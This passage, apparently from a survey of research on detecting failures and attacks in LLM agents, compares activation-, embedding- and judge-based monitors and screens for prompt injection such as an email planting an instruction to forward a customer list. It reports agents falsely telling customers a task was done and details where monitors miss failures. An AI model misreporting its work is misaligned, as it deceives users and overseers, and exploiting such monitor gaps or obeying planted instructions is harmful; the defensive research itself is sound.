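For the activation score, Naagarajan and Streif record the model's final-layer activations just before each step the agent takes. For Llama-3.1-8B this gives 4,096 numbers per step. They compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number over all steps of the successful runs. A step with activations hₜ then gets the score:

zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ) / σ‖ / √d

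This is the per-dimension standardised distance divided by the square root of d, the number of dimensions, so an ordinary step scores about 1. A run's score is the highest zₜ of any of its steps. Naagarajan and Streif chose the maximum in advance, reasoning that one abnormal step is enough to make a run abnormal. Longer runs have more chances to produce a high value, so they tend to score higher even when every step is ordinary. The score therefore has to be compared with run length.

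For the text score, SILENT-Bench embeds up to 4,000 characters of the agent's side of the conversation as a single vector, using the small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and takes the vector's cosine distance from the centroid of the successful runs. The distance isn't adjusted for how much each dimension normally varies. An operator can compute the text score for any agent, but the activation score requires access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models don't normally give.

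The threshold is a quantile of the successful runs' scores, so neither fitting the two scores nor setting the threshold uses labelled failures.

Successful runs were too scarce to set some aside for testing, so Naagarajan and Streif used leave-one-out scoring for the main results, comparing each successful run with a reference built from all the others. Including a run in its own reference can make a useless score look good. In a smaller corpus with only five retail successes, the activation score had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail when the reference included the run being scored, and 0.47 when it didn't.

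The threshold is also uncertain with so few successful runs. At a target false-positive rate of 10%, the standard error of that rate is almost 4 percentage points with 64 successful runs and 6.5 with 21.

### The main test

The main corpus has 660 runs, 64 of them successful. The agent attempted each task four times, and the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B played the customer.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
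| Hidden activations, standardised distance | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Text embedding, cosine distance | 0.551 |
| Language-model judge | 0.433 |

Activations did significantly better than both text embeddings and transcript length (p < 0.001). Naagarajan and Streif still report these differences after removing the effect of length from the scores. The text score was only slightly better than guessing.

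The advantage of activations over step counts is less certain. The 95% interval for activations runs from 0.708 to 0.857, which includes the step count's 0.716, and Naagarajan and Streif had not planned to test that comparison. An operator without access to activations would have done better on this corpus by counting steps than by embedding the text.

The mix of domains also affects the pooled figures. About 72% of the successes are airline runs, while 74% of the failures are retail runs, so a rule that flagged every retail run as suspicious, without reading any of them, would have an AUROC of 0.73. On the airline runs alone, which avoid this problem, activations scored 0.783 and text embeddings 0.694 (p = 0.044). The activation score therefore does more than separate retail from airline runs, but its lead over text is much smaller here than in the pooled test. Text embeddings did worst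 on retail. Naagarajan and Streif treat the within-domain comparisons as exploratory, and neither would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests they ran.

They also rebuilt two kinds of detector from earlier work that look for unusual structure in a run. One counts repeated tool calls and had an AUROC of 0.570, because an agent that gives up early doesn't loop. The other compares a run's sequence of tools with the sequences in successful runs and had an AUROC of 0.619.

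### Failures with no visible error

Many failed runs in SILENT-Bench contain tool errors. In the smaller corpus, 44% of the tool calls in airline runs and 72% of those in retail runs returned an error. Naagarajan and Streif therefore tested the scores separately on airline runs without tool errors, which included 73 failures and 62 successes. The AUROC of the activation score fell to 0.624 (95% interval 0.523 to 0.720). The text-embedding score reached 0.582, with an interval that includes 0.5. Both scores were therefore weak on the failures that an operator most needs a detector for, since a search for error messages can't find them.

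The language-model judge did even worse on the full corpus. Naagarajan and Streif gave each transcript to Mistral-Small-24B and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how likely the run was to have failed. It answered 100 for 640 of the 660 runs. To get a finer score, they then asked for a yes-or-no verdict and used the probability the model assigned to failure, which gave an AUROC of 0.433. The judge could read the conversation but not the database, and on τ-bench a successful run can end with the same polite hand-off as a failed one.

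A larger test of judges gave similar results. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false successes, in which the agent tells the customer it has done something it hasn't. The runs came from eight families of more capable models on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Advani tried five judges with several prompts, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence that the task was complete. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer judges may do better, but they still can't confirm a refund if the transcript doesn't show whether it went through.

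Simple classifiers trained on word frequencies in labelled runs did better, at about 0.83 on tasks they had not seen. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, the figure fell to about 0.69. This is another sign that text-based scores depend heavily on the setting where they were built.

### Wrong answers in arithmetic

An agent can also fail silently by finishing the task with a wrong answer. Naagarajan and Streif tested this with calculator-using agents on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and FinQA, a set of calculation problems based on financial reports.

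| Task and model | Runs (successes) | Length | Text | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-8B | 100 (29) | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| GSM8K, Qwen-7B | 1,319 (852) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-24B | 300 (233) | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| GSM8K, Qwen-32B | 300 (256) | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| FinQA, Llama-8B | 191 (58) | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| FinQA, Qwen-7B | 191 (74) | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
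| FinQA, Mistral-24B | 191 (97) | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Activations beat text in six of the seven tests, though the difference reached p < 0.05 in only three. Text did better for Mistral-24B on GSM8K, by 0.67 to 0.63, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.31). It also depends on scoring each run by its maximum distance over all steps. If runs were scored by the distance at their last step, the two would tie at 0.67.

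Transcript length did as well as activations or better in three of the seven tests, and much better on GSM8K with Llama-8B. It is still risky to rely on, because failing runs can be longer or shorter than successful ones. They tend to be longer on τ-bench, but in *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a study of coding agents, silent failures correlated with shorter runs (r = −0.26) because an agent that misread the problem early tended to finish quickly. A rule that flags long runs would rank many of those failures as the safest runs in the set.

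### When a different model plays the customer

Text embeddings had looked much better in the smaller corpus, which has 165 runs and 21 successes. In that corpus, GPT-4o played the customer, and the agent used greedy decoding, always choosing its most probable next token. The main corpus differed in both the customer's model and the decoding. Naagarajan and Streif separated the two changes by adding a corpus that kept greedy decoding but used the main corpus's customer model.

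| Customer | Agent's decoding | Runs (successes) | Text | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Greedy | 165 (21) | 0.805 | 0.781 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Greedy | 150 (13) | 0.547 | 0.810 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Random sampling | 660 (64) | 0.551 | 0.787 |

The text score dropped from 0.805 to 0.547 when the customer changed but hardly moved when the decoding changed. Scores from activations stayed close to 0.8 throughout. The middle corpus has only 13 successes, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but the result from the 660 runs is almost the same. The drop also varied in size, and the text score still reached 0.745 on airline runs alone with the Qwen customer and greedy decoding.

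Naagarajan and Streif did not establish why the text score is so sensitive, but other studies suggest an explanation. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on τ-bench. They scored how closely each simulator matched people's communication style, with 100 as a perfect match. Claude 3 Haiku scored 22 and Qwen3-235B scored 61. Separate groups of people scored 87 when compared with each other. The simulators also tended to give all their information at the start, whereas people reveal it gradually.

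The agent's language changes with the customer's. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had the same GPT-4o agent serve both simulated and human customers on retail tasks. The agent used polite phrases such as "please" and "thank you" in 52% of its turns with simulated customers and 41% with people. An embedding of the agent's text will pick up these differences in style. If successful conversations vary widely in style, their embeddings will be scattered far from their centroid, and a failure will no longer stand out by its distance.

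Changing the model that plays the customer can also change which runs succeed, and therefore which runs are in the reference set. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the customer model. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), the same kind of change raised one model's score on τ²-bench retail tasks from 57.0% to 80.7%.

Operators risk a mismatch if they build a reference set from simulated customers and then use it on real ones. Naagarajan and Streif's drop from 0.805 to 0.547 happened without that mismatch, because they built a new reference set for each customer. Collecting new successful runs after a change therefore might not have restored the text score. It also wouldn't have revealed the problem, since detecting a collapse in recall requires known failures.

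Naagarajan and Streif tested an outdated reference for activations by building it from greedy airline runs and applying it to runs with random sampling. The AUROC was 0.793, compared with 0.814 for a reference built from the new runs. They didn't test a change as large as replacing simulated customers with real ones.

The activation score was also less affected by failures included in the reference set by mistake. Naagarajan and Streif added failing runs to the 21 successes in the smaller corpus until failures made up 30% of the reference. The text score's AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.753, while the activation score's rose from 0.842 to 0.849. (These figures are higher than the ones in the table because they don't use leave-one-out scoring.) Naagarajan and Streif's explanation is that most steps in a failing run are normal, so the run barely shifts an average taken over steps. The text reference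 has only one vector per run, so each failure adds its unusual wording to the centroid.

### Text embeddings with labelled failures

Embeddings can still contain information about success, despite the weak text result. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, collected 50 runs of each task from each of three models and embedded every action and every response from the environment. They averaged these embeddings into one vector per run. For each task, they computed one centroid for successful runs and one for failed runs, and scored new runs by which centroid was closer. On τ²-bench, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90.

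Unlike SILENT-Bench, their setup uses labelled failures, compares only runs of the same task, includes tool outputs and uses a larger encoder, all of which probably help. Comparing only runs of the same task may matter a great deal. A single centroid for all airline and retail tasks averages conversations about many different requests, so a run's distance from it depends largely on what the customer wanted. When every run has the same request, more of the remaining variation comes from how the agent handled it.

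Few operators could copy this setup directly, because each classifier was trained on about 33 labelled runs of the same task. Gill and colleagues also discarded tasks that the agent always passed or always failed. The setup would suit an operator with a few very common requests, such as returns of a single item, better than one whose customers all want something different.

### Adding three signals

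Naagarajan and Streif also combined the activation score, the text score and a tool signal, which detects words such as "error" or "not found" in what the tools return. They standardised each one on the successful runs and added the three with equal weights. The tool signal exists only for the smaller corpus of 165 runs, in which GPT-4o played the customer, so all results for the sum come from that corpus.

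| Score | AUROC, reference includes the scored run | AUROC, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.842 | 0.781 |
| Text | 0.857 | 0.805 |
| Sum of three, equal weights | 0.859 | 0.813 |
| Sum of three, weights tuned on labelled runs | 0.862 | not reported |

With leave-one-out scoring, the sum scored 0.008 higher than text alone. Without it, the gain was 0.002, and tuning the weights on labelled successes and failures added another 0.003. These differences are far too small to distinguish from chance with 21 successes.

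The sum's recall depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts:

| False-positive rate | Successes flagged, of 21 | Activations | Text | Sum of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

At 5%, the sum catches 12 more of the 144 failures than text alone. At 10% it catches one more, and at 20% it catches 11 fewer. The gain at 5% would be useful if it were real, but that threshold depends on the score of a single successful run.

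The activation and text scores catch partly different failures. With each set to a 10% false-positive rate, both flagged 62 of the 144 failures, only the activation score flagged 18, only the text score flagged 28, and both missed 36. Where the two disagreed, Naagarajan and Streif found that the activation score tended to catch correctly formed tool calls with invented details, such as the placeholder order number #W0000000. The text score tended to catch very short runs in which the agent handed the customer over at once. Such runs have distinctive wording but only one step for the activation score to measure.

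From these counts, the OR rule would catch 108 failures, or 75%. It would catch 83% if the two scores missed failures independently, so their misses overlap considerably. The OR rule would also flag between two and four of the 21 successes. Whether the second scorer helps depends on how many of these false alarms the two scores share, which Naagarajan and Streif don't report. With four false alarms, the pair would do slightly worse than text alone, which catches 113 failures at that rate. With two, the pair would do clearly better, since text alone then catches only 90.

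These results also come from the corpus where text embeddings worked well. Nobody has measured the sum on the 660 runs, where the text score was close to chance. If the scores there were Gaussian and independent, as in the earlier example, adding activations and text with equal weights would give an AUROC of about 0.74, lower than the 0.787 for activations alone. An operator who had only successful runs could not tell that adding the text score had lowered the AUROC.

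Advani found a somewhat larger gain from combining scorers of different kinds. Giving a word-frequency classifier 75% of the weight and the best judge 25% raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.855. The classifier's and judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.41, so the much weaker judge could still contribute. The classifier takes about a millisecond per run and the judge about four seconds, and Advani concludes that whether the gain is worthwhile depends on how much delay the operator can accept.

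### Ranking runs for review

At a 10% false-positive rate, the three-signal sum had a precision of 0.98 in the test, but only because 87% of the runs in that corpus failed. Naagarajan and Streif recalculated precision for more realistic base rates. If 5% of runs fail, precision is 0.25, and if 1% fail, it is 0.06. Lowering the false-positive rate to 5% raises these figures to 0.38 and 0.10. All four estimates assume that recall stays as high as in the smaller corpus, which is optimistic if a change of customer can disable one of the three signals.

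Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a detector should rank runs for human review, not replace it. Even a precision of 0.25 makes review far more efficient than random sampling. Among 10,000 runs with 500 failures, the detector would flag about 1,270 runs, including 316 failures, compared with about 63 failures in a random sample of the same size. They also warn that a company could use a cheap detector to find failing runs and quietly drop them, so they recommend keeping the alerts in the audit trail.

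Advani gives similar advice for the word-frequency classifier. When it flagged the top 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, and half of its alerts were correct. This recall isn't comparable with the 13% Advani reports for the best judge, because the reported precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its runs could find only 22% of the false successes. AUROC is a fairer comparison, and the classifier still scores higher on it.

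For high-stakes tasks, Advani recommends checking directly whether the agent's actions had the claimed effect. If the shop's agent tells a customer it has sent a $40 refund, the operator can look for the refund in the payment records.

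## Detectors trained on normal agent traces

Gill and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all the steps in a run, and SILENT-Bench embedded a run's text as a single vector. Both methods lose most of the detail about individual steps. Three systems from 2025 and 2026, Trajectory Guard, MASC and LumiMAS, keep the steps separate. Each trains a network on traces (step-by-step records) of normal runs to learn which steps usually follow which, and uses the network's error on a new run as the deviation score.

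### How averaging hides a bad step

Suppose the shop's agent takes n steps, and one of them has an embedding at distance D from the centre of the normal steps. When the embeddings are averaged, that step moves the vector for the whole run by only D/n. If steps vary independently, the standard deviation of the average is also smaller than that of a single step by a factor of √n, so the bad step's distance in standard deviations shrinks by √n rather than n. A step four standard deviations from normal moves the average of a 4-step run by two standard deviations, which a detector might notice. In a 40-step run, it moves the average by 0.63 standard deviations, which is well within normal variation.

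An average also ignores the sequence of steps. An agent that pays a refund and then checks the order has the same average as one that checks first. Scoring each step separately and keeping the highest score avoids the dilution, but it still can't detect that the payment came too early.

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) tried standard anomaly detectors on averaged embeddings before building a sequence model. The data were plans, which list the steps an agent would take for a task. The detectors reached an F1 of at most 0.69. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high.

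### Trajectory Guard

Trajectory Guard is a recurrent autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds a whole sequence of steps instead of a single embedding. It processes a plan as follows:

1. The encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 turns the task description and each step into an embedding of 384 numbers.
2. A small network reduces the task's embedding to a vector t of 128 numbers.
3. A gated recurrent unit, which reads one step at a time and updates a running summary, goes through the steps in order. Its summary after the last step is a vector v, also of 128 numbers.
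4. Another gated recurrent unit tries to rebuild all the step embeddings from v.

A ten-step plan starts as 3,840 numbers, more than v can store. The network has to rely on regularities in the plans it trained on, and its reconstruction should be worse for plans that break them, so reconstruction error can serve as a deviation score.

Advani trained the network on 5,752 normal plans to minimise a loss with two parts:

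loss = matching loss + 0.5 × reconstruction loss

matching loss = max(0, d(t, v) − d(t, v′) + 1)

reconstruction loss = average of (original − rebuilt)² over all the numbers in the step embeddings

Here d is a distance and v′ is the summary of a plan for another task in the same training batch. The matching loss is zero when a task is closer to its own plan than to the other plan by at least 1. The matching loss is meant to catch plans that are sensible but wrong for the task, such as a delivery plan for a refund request. The reconstruction loss is meant to catch malformed sequences, such as a tool call with nonsensical arguments.

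An ablation, which retrains the model with a part removed, gave an F1 of 0.82 with the matching loss alone, 0.75 with the reconstruction loss alone and 0.92 with both. The set was balanced, so flagging every plan would have scored 0.67. Combining the losses helped, but Advani doesn't break the results down by type of fault, so we can't tell whether each loss catches the faults it was designed for.

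The ablation also does not show how much a second, independent scorer would help. Both losses train the same vector v from the same embeddings, so scores based on either loss will miss any anomaly that the encoder doesn't capture. Part of the improvement may also come from training a better v on two objectives, rather than from adding a second score.

To make faulty plans for testing, Advani had GPT-5 insert one, two or three wrong steps into normal ones. The main test had 1,000 normal plans and 836 faulty ones. They came from two sources: Galileo, where steps are short commands in plain English, and AgentAlign, where they are structured tool calls. Trajectory Guard's F1 was 0.88 on Galileo and 0.94 on AgentAlign. Advani doesn't give false-positive rates, but the precision, the recall and the number of plans imply them approximately:

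| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 5% |
| Variational autoencoder on averages | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 8% |
| One-class support vector machine on averages | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 73% |
| Isolation forest on averages | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 78% |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 as judge | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 10% |

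The one-class support vector machine and the isolation forest did no better than guessing, since they flagged normal plans at least as often as faulty ones. The variational autoencoder caught 57% of the faulty plans with few false alarms, so averaging had kept some of the information that distinguishes faulty plans from normal ones. Gemini was more accurate than Trajectory Guard but slower, taking 603 milliseconds per plan against 32.

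Trajectory Guard's false-positive rate was about 9% on Galileo and 4% on AgentAlign. Its precision of 0.94 depends on a test set in which 46% of the plans are faulty. If only 100 plans in 10,000 were faulty, it would raise 91 true alerts and about 495 false ones, and its precision would fall to 16%. The detector also does worse on long plans, with an F1 of 0.87 for plans of 11 or more steps and 0.96 for plans of two to five. According to Advani, 128 numbers are too few for a long plan, so even a normal one is hard to rebuild.

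### Are the synthetic faults too easy?

In one of Advani's examples, a telecom customer wants four things, including a check of roaming charges and a phone upgrade. GPT-5's version swaps two of the steps and adds "Search for new applications to download" and "Check for scheduled tower maintenance", so a third of the plan is irrelevant to the request. Real failures can be much smaller, such as one wrong account number, or may consist only of correct steps in the wrong order. GPT-5 was told to inject anomalous steps, so the test provides little evidence about ordering errors, even though a sequence model should have its clearest advantage there.

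Inserting steps also makes a plan longer. Advani didn't report how well plan length alone would do, although transcript length beat text embeddings in SILENT-Bench. The operating threshold depends on synthetic faults too, because Advani chose the value that gave the highest F1 on a validation set containing them. Advani acknowledges that relying on faults GPT-5 wrote risks circularity.

Synthetic faults can be more realistic than this. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one step of a successful run and had a language model write the steps after it, so that the error affected the rest of the run. They then fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model on more than 50,000 labelled runs, half of them faulty. It reached a macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for normal and faulty runs, of 0.82, compared with 0.70 without fine-tuning. However, a language model wrote the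 later steps of only the faulty runs, so the detector may have learned to recognise that model's style.

Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on failures that GPT-5 didn't write. It flagged 86% of 3,802 attacked runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of 184 failed runs from Who&When, a collection of logs from systems in which several language-model agents pass work to one another. These figures are hard to interpret because the test included no normal runs from either source. A detector that flagged every run would have scored 100%, as two of the language-model judges did on Who&When. Trajectory Guard's training data included no logs from these sources, so it may have flagged some runs because their format was unfamiliar.

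This gap is unavoidable for Who&When because the dataset consists entirely of failure logs, according to *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced it. RAS-Eval includes normal runs, and *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) used 605 of them. The same runs could have been used to measure Trajectory Guard's false-positive rate.

Zavrak's results also suggest that a detector doesn't always need the order of steps. Zavrak embedded the arguments and the response of every tool call with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, then took the average and the maximum of each dimension over the run. A tree-based classifier trained on labelled attacks reached an AUROC of 0.975 with these vectors, catching 93% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 7%. The best network that also used the connections between calls reached 0.917.

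Most of these attacks are fairly conspicuous, though, since 82% change both what the agent sends to a tool and what comes back. In one test run of that network, recall was 0.87 on such attacks and 0.37 on those that change only what the agent sends, for example by changing a file path. Zavrak attributes the low figure to how little a single changed argument alters the embedding. Learning the order of the steps wouldn't fix this, because the embedding of the step itself barely reflects the change.

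Zavrak found that using the same tasks in training and test data can also inflate a detector's score. One network's AUROC was 0.992 with shared tasks and 0.891 with separate ones. Advani kept the test plans out of training but doesn't report separating the data by task.

### MASC: predicting the next step

Unlike Trajectory Guard, which needs the complete plan before it can score anything, MASC scores each step of a multi-agent system as it happens. *Metacognitive Self-Correction for Multi-Agent System via Prototype-Guided Next-Execution Reconstruction* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first shows that faulty steps in the Who&When dataset don't look unusual on their own. In the part of the dataset with automatically designed agent teams, the average embedding of the faulty steps was only 0.25 away from the average of the normal steps, while normal steps were typically 1.45 apart. Scoring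 steps by their distance from the centroid of normal steps would therefore detect very few of the faulty ones.

MASC instead tests whether a step fits what came before. It embeds the user's question and every earlier step, together with a description of the agent that took the step. A frozen language model, Llama-3.1-8B, processes this sequence, and a small trained layer converts its output into a prediction of the next step's embedding. If the history of a refund suggests the agent will check the order next, but the agent pays the customer instead, the predicted embedding should be far from the actual one.

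Early in a run there is little history to predict from, so Shen and colleagues add a prototype, a learned vector that represents a typical normal step. With x for the embedding of the actual step, x̂ for the prediction and c for the prototype, the score is:

deviation score = α ‖x̂ − x‖² + β (1 − cos(x̂, c))

The weights α and β set the balance between the two terms. The second term compares the prototype with the predicted step, not the actual one, so its value is fixed before the agent acts. It can show that a run has taken an unusual course, but it can't detect a bad step directly. For the first step, it depends only on the user's question.

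The prototype may still help during training, where a similar term pulls predictions towards the prototype and could keep them stable when history is short. In an ablation, removing either the prototype or the next-step prediction made detection worse. But the two terms are a poor example of a dual scorer, because both depend on the same prediction and only one uses the output under test.

Shen and colleagues compared MASC with two classifiers that had labelled errors to learn from. One used embeddings from a small BERT-type encoder (all-MiniLM-L6-v2 again) and the other used Llama's hidden activations. Both classified each step without its history. The test covered two parts of Who&When, with and without access to the correct answer to the user's question:

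| Part of Who&When | BERT classifier, AUROC | Llama classifier, AUROC | MASC, AUROC | Error step located by MASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted teams, answer given | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 18% |
| Handcrafted teams, no answer | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 21% |
| Automated teams, answer given | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 19% |
| Automated teams, no answer | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 22% |

MASC beat the BERT classifier by 0.05 to 0.085 in all four tests. In Shen and colleagues' plots, the scores of normal and faulty steps overlap heavily for plain BERT embeddings and less for MASC. The paper doesn't report a false-positive rate, but with an AUROC of 0.76 and dozens of normal steps for each faulty one, most alerts would be false.

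The comparison probably overstates the value of training without labels. Shen and colleagues trained every method on 20% of the logs, about 37 runs, which is very little for a classifier that has to learn from labelled errors. MASC could also use the history, which the classifiers couldn't, so the result is stronger evidence for using context than for using prediction error. Who&When contains only failed runs, so a training step that counts as normal may come after the decisive error and build on it.

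A more practical test measured whether the alerts improved the agents' answers. When MASC flags a step, a correction agent reviews it and either revises it or replies that no correction is needed, so the two form a cascade. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 87.1% to 89.6%, averaged over three ways of connecting the agents. With the BERT classifier as the detector, accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, and with the Llama classifier it fell by 0.9 points. A poor detector can lower accuracy because each false alarm gives the correction agent a chance to spoil a correct step.

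### LumiMAS: what a second stage buys

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) also monitors multi-agent systems, but its final stage is a language model that can overrule an alert. The paper measures recall and false-positive rate with and without this stage, so its results show directly what a second scorer improved and what it made worse.

LumiMAS encodes each log in two ways. It computes 35 numbers per agent, such as running time, tokens used, failed tool calls and repeated actions, and it embeds every output of the language model with all-MiniLM-L6-v2. For each encoding, a separate recurrent autoencoder learns to rebuild sequences from normal runs. A third autoencoder learns to rebuild the compressed vectors from both together, and its reconstruction error is the combined score.

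Solomon and colleagues collected more than 2,000 normal runs for each application and tested on 100 normal and 100 faulty ones. They set the threshold using known failures, as in Trajectory Guard. If the combined autoencoder flags a log, an agent based on GPT-4o mini classifies it as "benign" or as one of several kinds of failure. A "benign" label cancels the alert, so the pair follows the AND rule in sequence.

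| Failure | Recall, autoencoder only | Recall, with classifier | False-positive rate, autoencoder only | False-positive rate, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answer | 0.63 | 0.58 | 10% | 2% |
| Biased answer | 0.69 | 0.62 | 37% | 31% |
| Injected misinformation | 0.90 | 0.75 | 27% | 7% |
| Injected prompt that wastes computation | 1.00 | 0.83 | 27% | 4% |
| Injected backdoor | 0.51 | 0.50 | 27% | 4% |
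| Instructions hidden in a web page | 0.97 | 0.85 | 3% | 0% |
| Poisoned database | 0.64 | 0.60 | 64% | 22% |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.68 | 28% | 10% |

On average, the classifier removed almost two-thirds of the false alarms and about a ninth of the true ones. If 100 runs in 10,000 were faulty, it would remove about 1,770 false alarms and 9 true ones. Precision would rise only from 3% to 6%, compared with 87% for the same detector and classifier in the balanced test.

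An operator could also reduce false alarms by raising the autoencoder's threshold. If the scores followed the Gaussian pattern used earlier, a threshold strict enough for a 10% false-positive rate would leave a recall of roughly 0.5. The classifier kept recall at 0.68, so it added information that the autoencoder's score lacked. It also requires more computation and raises the average time per run from less than 0.15 seconds to between 7 and 13 seconds.

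The improvement is smaller than the language-model classifier's own accuracy would suggest. In a separate test on unfiltered logs, it classified 95 of 100 normal runs as benign. If its errors were independent of the autoencoder's, it would have kept about 5% of the autoencoder's false alarms, for a final false-positive rate of 1.4%. It actually kept 36%, including most of those in the bias test and a quarter of those in the other tests. The comparison is rough because the two sets of normal runs may have come from different mixes of applications, but it suggests that normal runs that were hard for the autoencoder to classify were also hard for the language model, although the two work in very different ways.

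Filtering with the autoencoder can also do worse than using a language model alone. When Solomon and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge every run of the bias test, it caught 88% of the biased runs with a 24% false-positive rate. The cascade caught fewer and raised more false alarms. The judge was also better on the poisoned database, but on hidden web instructions it flagged 70% of normal runs, while the cascade flagged none. The better arrangement depends on the type of failure, which an operator may not know in advance.

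Combining the execution and text records inside one autoencoder had mixed results as well. Solomon and colleagues rebuilt their travel-planning application with a different agent framework and tested it with injected misinformation:

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Execution record | 0.65 | 43% |
| Text record | 0.88 | 9% |
| Combined | 0.74 | 38% |
| Combined, with classifier | 0.56 | 9% |

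The execution record was barely informative, and adding it to the text record hurt detection. Even after the classifier had removed most of the false alarms, the combined detector caught far fewer attacks than the text record alone did at the same false-positive rate. Feeding both records into a single autoencoder, instead of combining their compressed vectors, had mixed results. In the original applications, the single autoencoder raised recall on the poisoned database from 0.61 to 0.82 and lowered the false-positive rate from 65% to 38%, but on hallucinations it raised the false-positive rate from 12% to 33%.

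All these figures apply only while the application stays as it was during training. Solomon and colleagues tested two changes to the travel planner. Rewording one agent's description raised the false-positive rate only from 25% to 27%, but giving the agents a new weather-checking tool raised it to 89%. Retraining takes little more than an hour on an ordinary processor, but the operator first has to collect normal runs that use the new tool.

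## ZEDD and Trust The Typical: screening text for attacks

LumiMAS and the other trace detectors look for unusual behaviour, which may appear only once an attack has started to work. An operator can also screen the text an agent reads before the agent acts on it. Suppose someone emails the shop's agent about a late parcel, and the last paragraph tells the agent to forward the customer list. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents ZEDD, a detector that would compare this email with a version that lacks the last paragraph. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents T3, which would compare the email with a large collection of harmless messages.

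When a detector compares two versions of the same email, most of the distance between them should come from the planted instruction, because both versions are about the parcel. If the detector instead compares an email with a general collection, an innocent email on an unusual subject can look as suspicious as an attack. But a collection is always available, so the detector can use it on real emails, which arrive without a clean version for comparison.

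### How ZEDD scores an email

ZEDD's attack emails come from a public competition. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 participants submitted 461,640 emails meant to make an email assistant send a message its user hadn't asked for. Only about 29,000 distinct emails triggered the assistant's sending tool, so most of the attacks in ZEDD's data probably failed.

Sekar and colleagues removed duplicates and non-English emails. They had GPT-3.5 sort the attacks into five categories and write a clean version of each, keeping the original task but dropping the malicious part. This gave them about 86,000 attack pairs. They used OpenAI's models to generate another 86,000 pairs in which both texts are clean.

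Next, Sekar and colleagues fine-tuned an encoder on roughly 12,000 of these pairs, labelled as clean or attack, so that it would embed the two texts of a clean pair close together and those of an attack pair far apart. To score a new pair, ZEDD embeds both texts and computes the cosine distance between the embeddings, which they call drift.

ZEDD sets its threshold by fitting a two-component Gaussian mixture to the drift scores. The mixture treats the scores as coming from two overlapping bell curves and estimates the centre, width and share of each without using labels. ZEDD assumes that the curve with the lower centre contains the clean pairs. The threshold is the score x at which the two curves, weighted by their shares, are equally high:

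clean share × clean density at x = attack share × attack density at x

Suppose clean pairs centre on a drift of 0.1 and attack pairs on 0.7, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. If half the pairs are attacks, the threshold is 0.40. If only 1% are, it rises to about 0.48, because a borderline score is then more likely to come from a clean pair.

A search then adjusts the threshold towards two preset targets, which are to flag at most 3% of clean pairs and about 50% of all pairs. The second target matches the test data, where exactly half the pairs are attacks. In a mailbox where 1% of emails are attacks, flagging half the mail would mean flagging at least 49% of the normal emails. The 3% cap would presumably take priority because the 50% target is soft, but Sekar and colleagues didn't test a mailbox with few attacks. With so few, the mixture might also split the clean emails into two groups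 and treat one as attacks.

If the mixture fails to converge or gives unstable results, ZEDD falls back on kernel density estimation, which smooths the scores into a single curve without assuming bell shapes. ZEDD then uses the curve's peaks and the valley between them to separate clean pairs from attacks. The fallback sets a threshold on the same drift scores, so it can't catch an attack with low drift. Because it runs only when the mixture has failed, it doesn't add false alarms of its own as a second scorer would under the OR rule.

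### Results by encoder and category

Sekar and colleagues tested ZEDD on 51,603 pairs, of which 25,802 were attack pairs and 25,801 clean. They tried four encoders separately and never combined them. One was Sentence-BERT, a small model built for embedding sentences, and the others came from general language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of pairs flagged at the 3% cap:

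| Type of pair | Sentence-BERT | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
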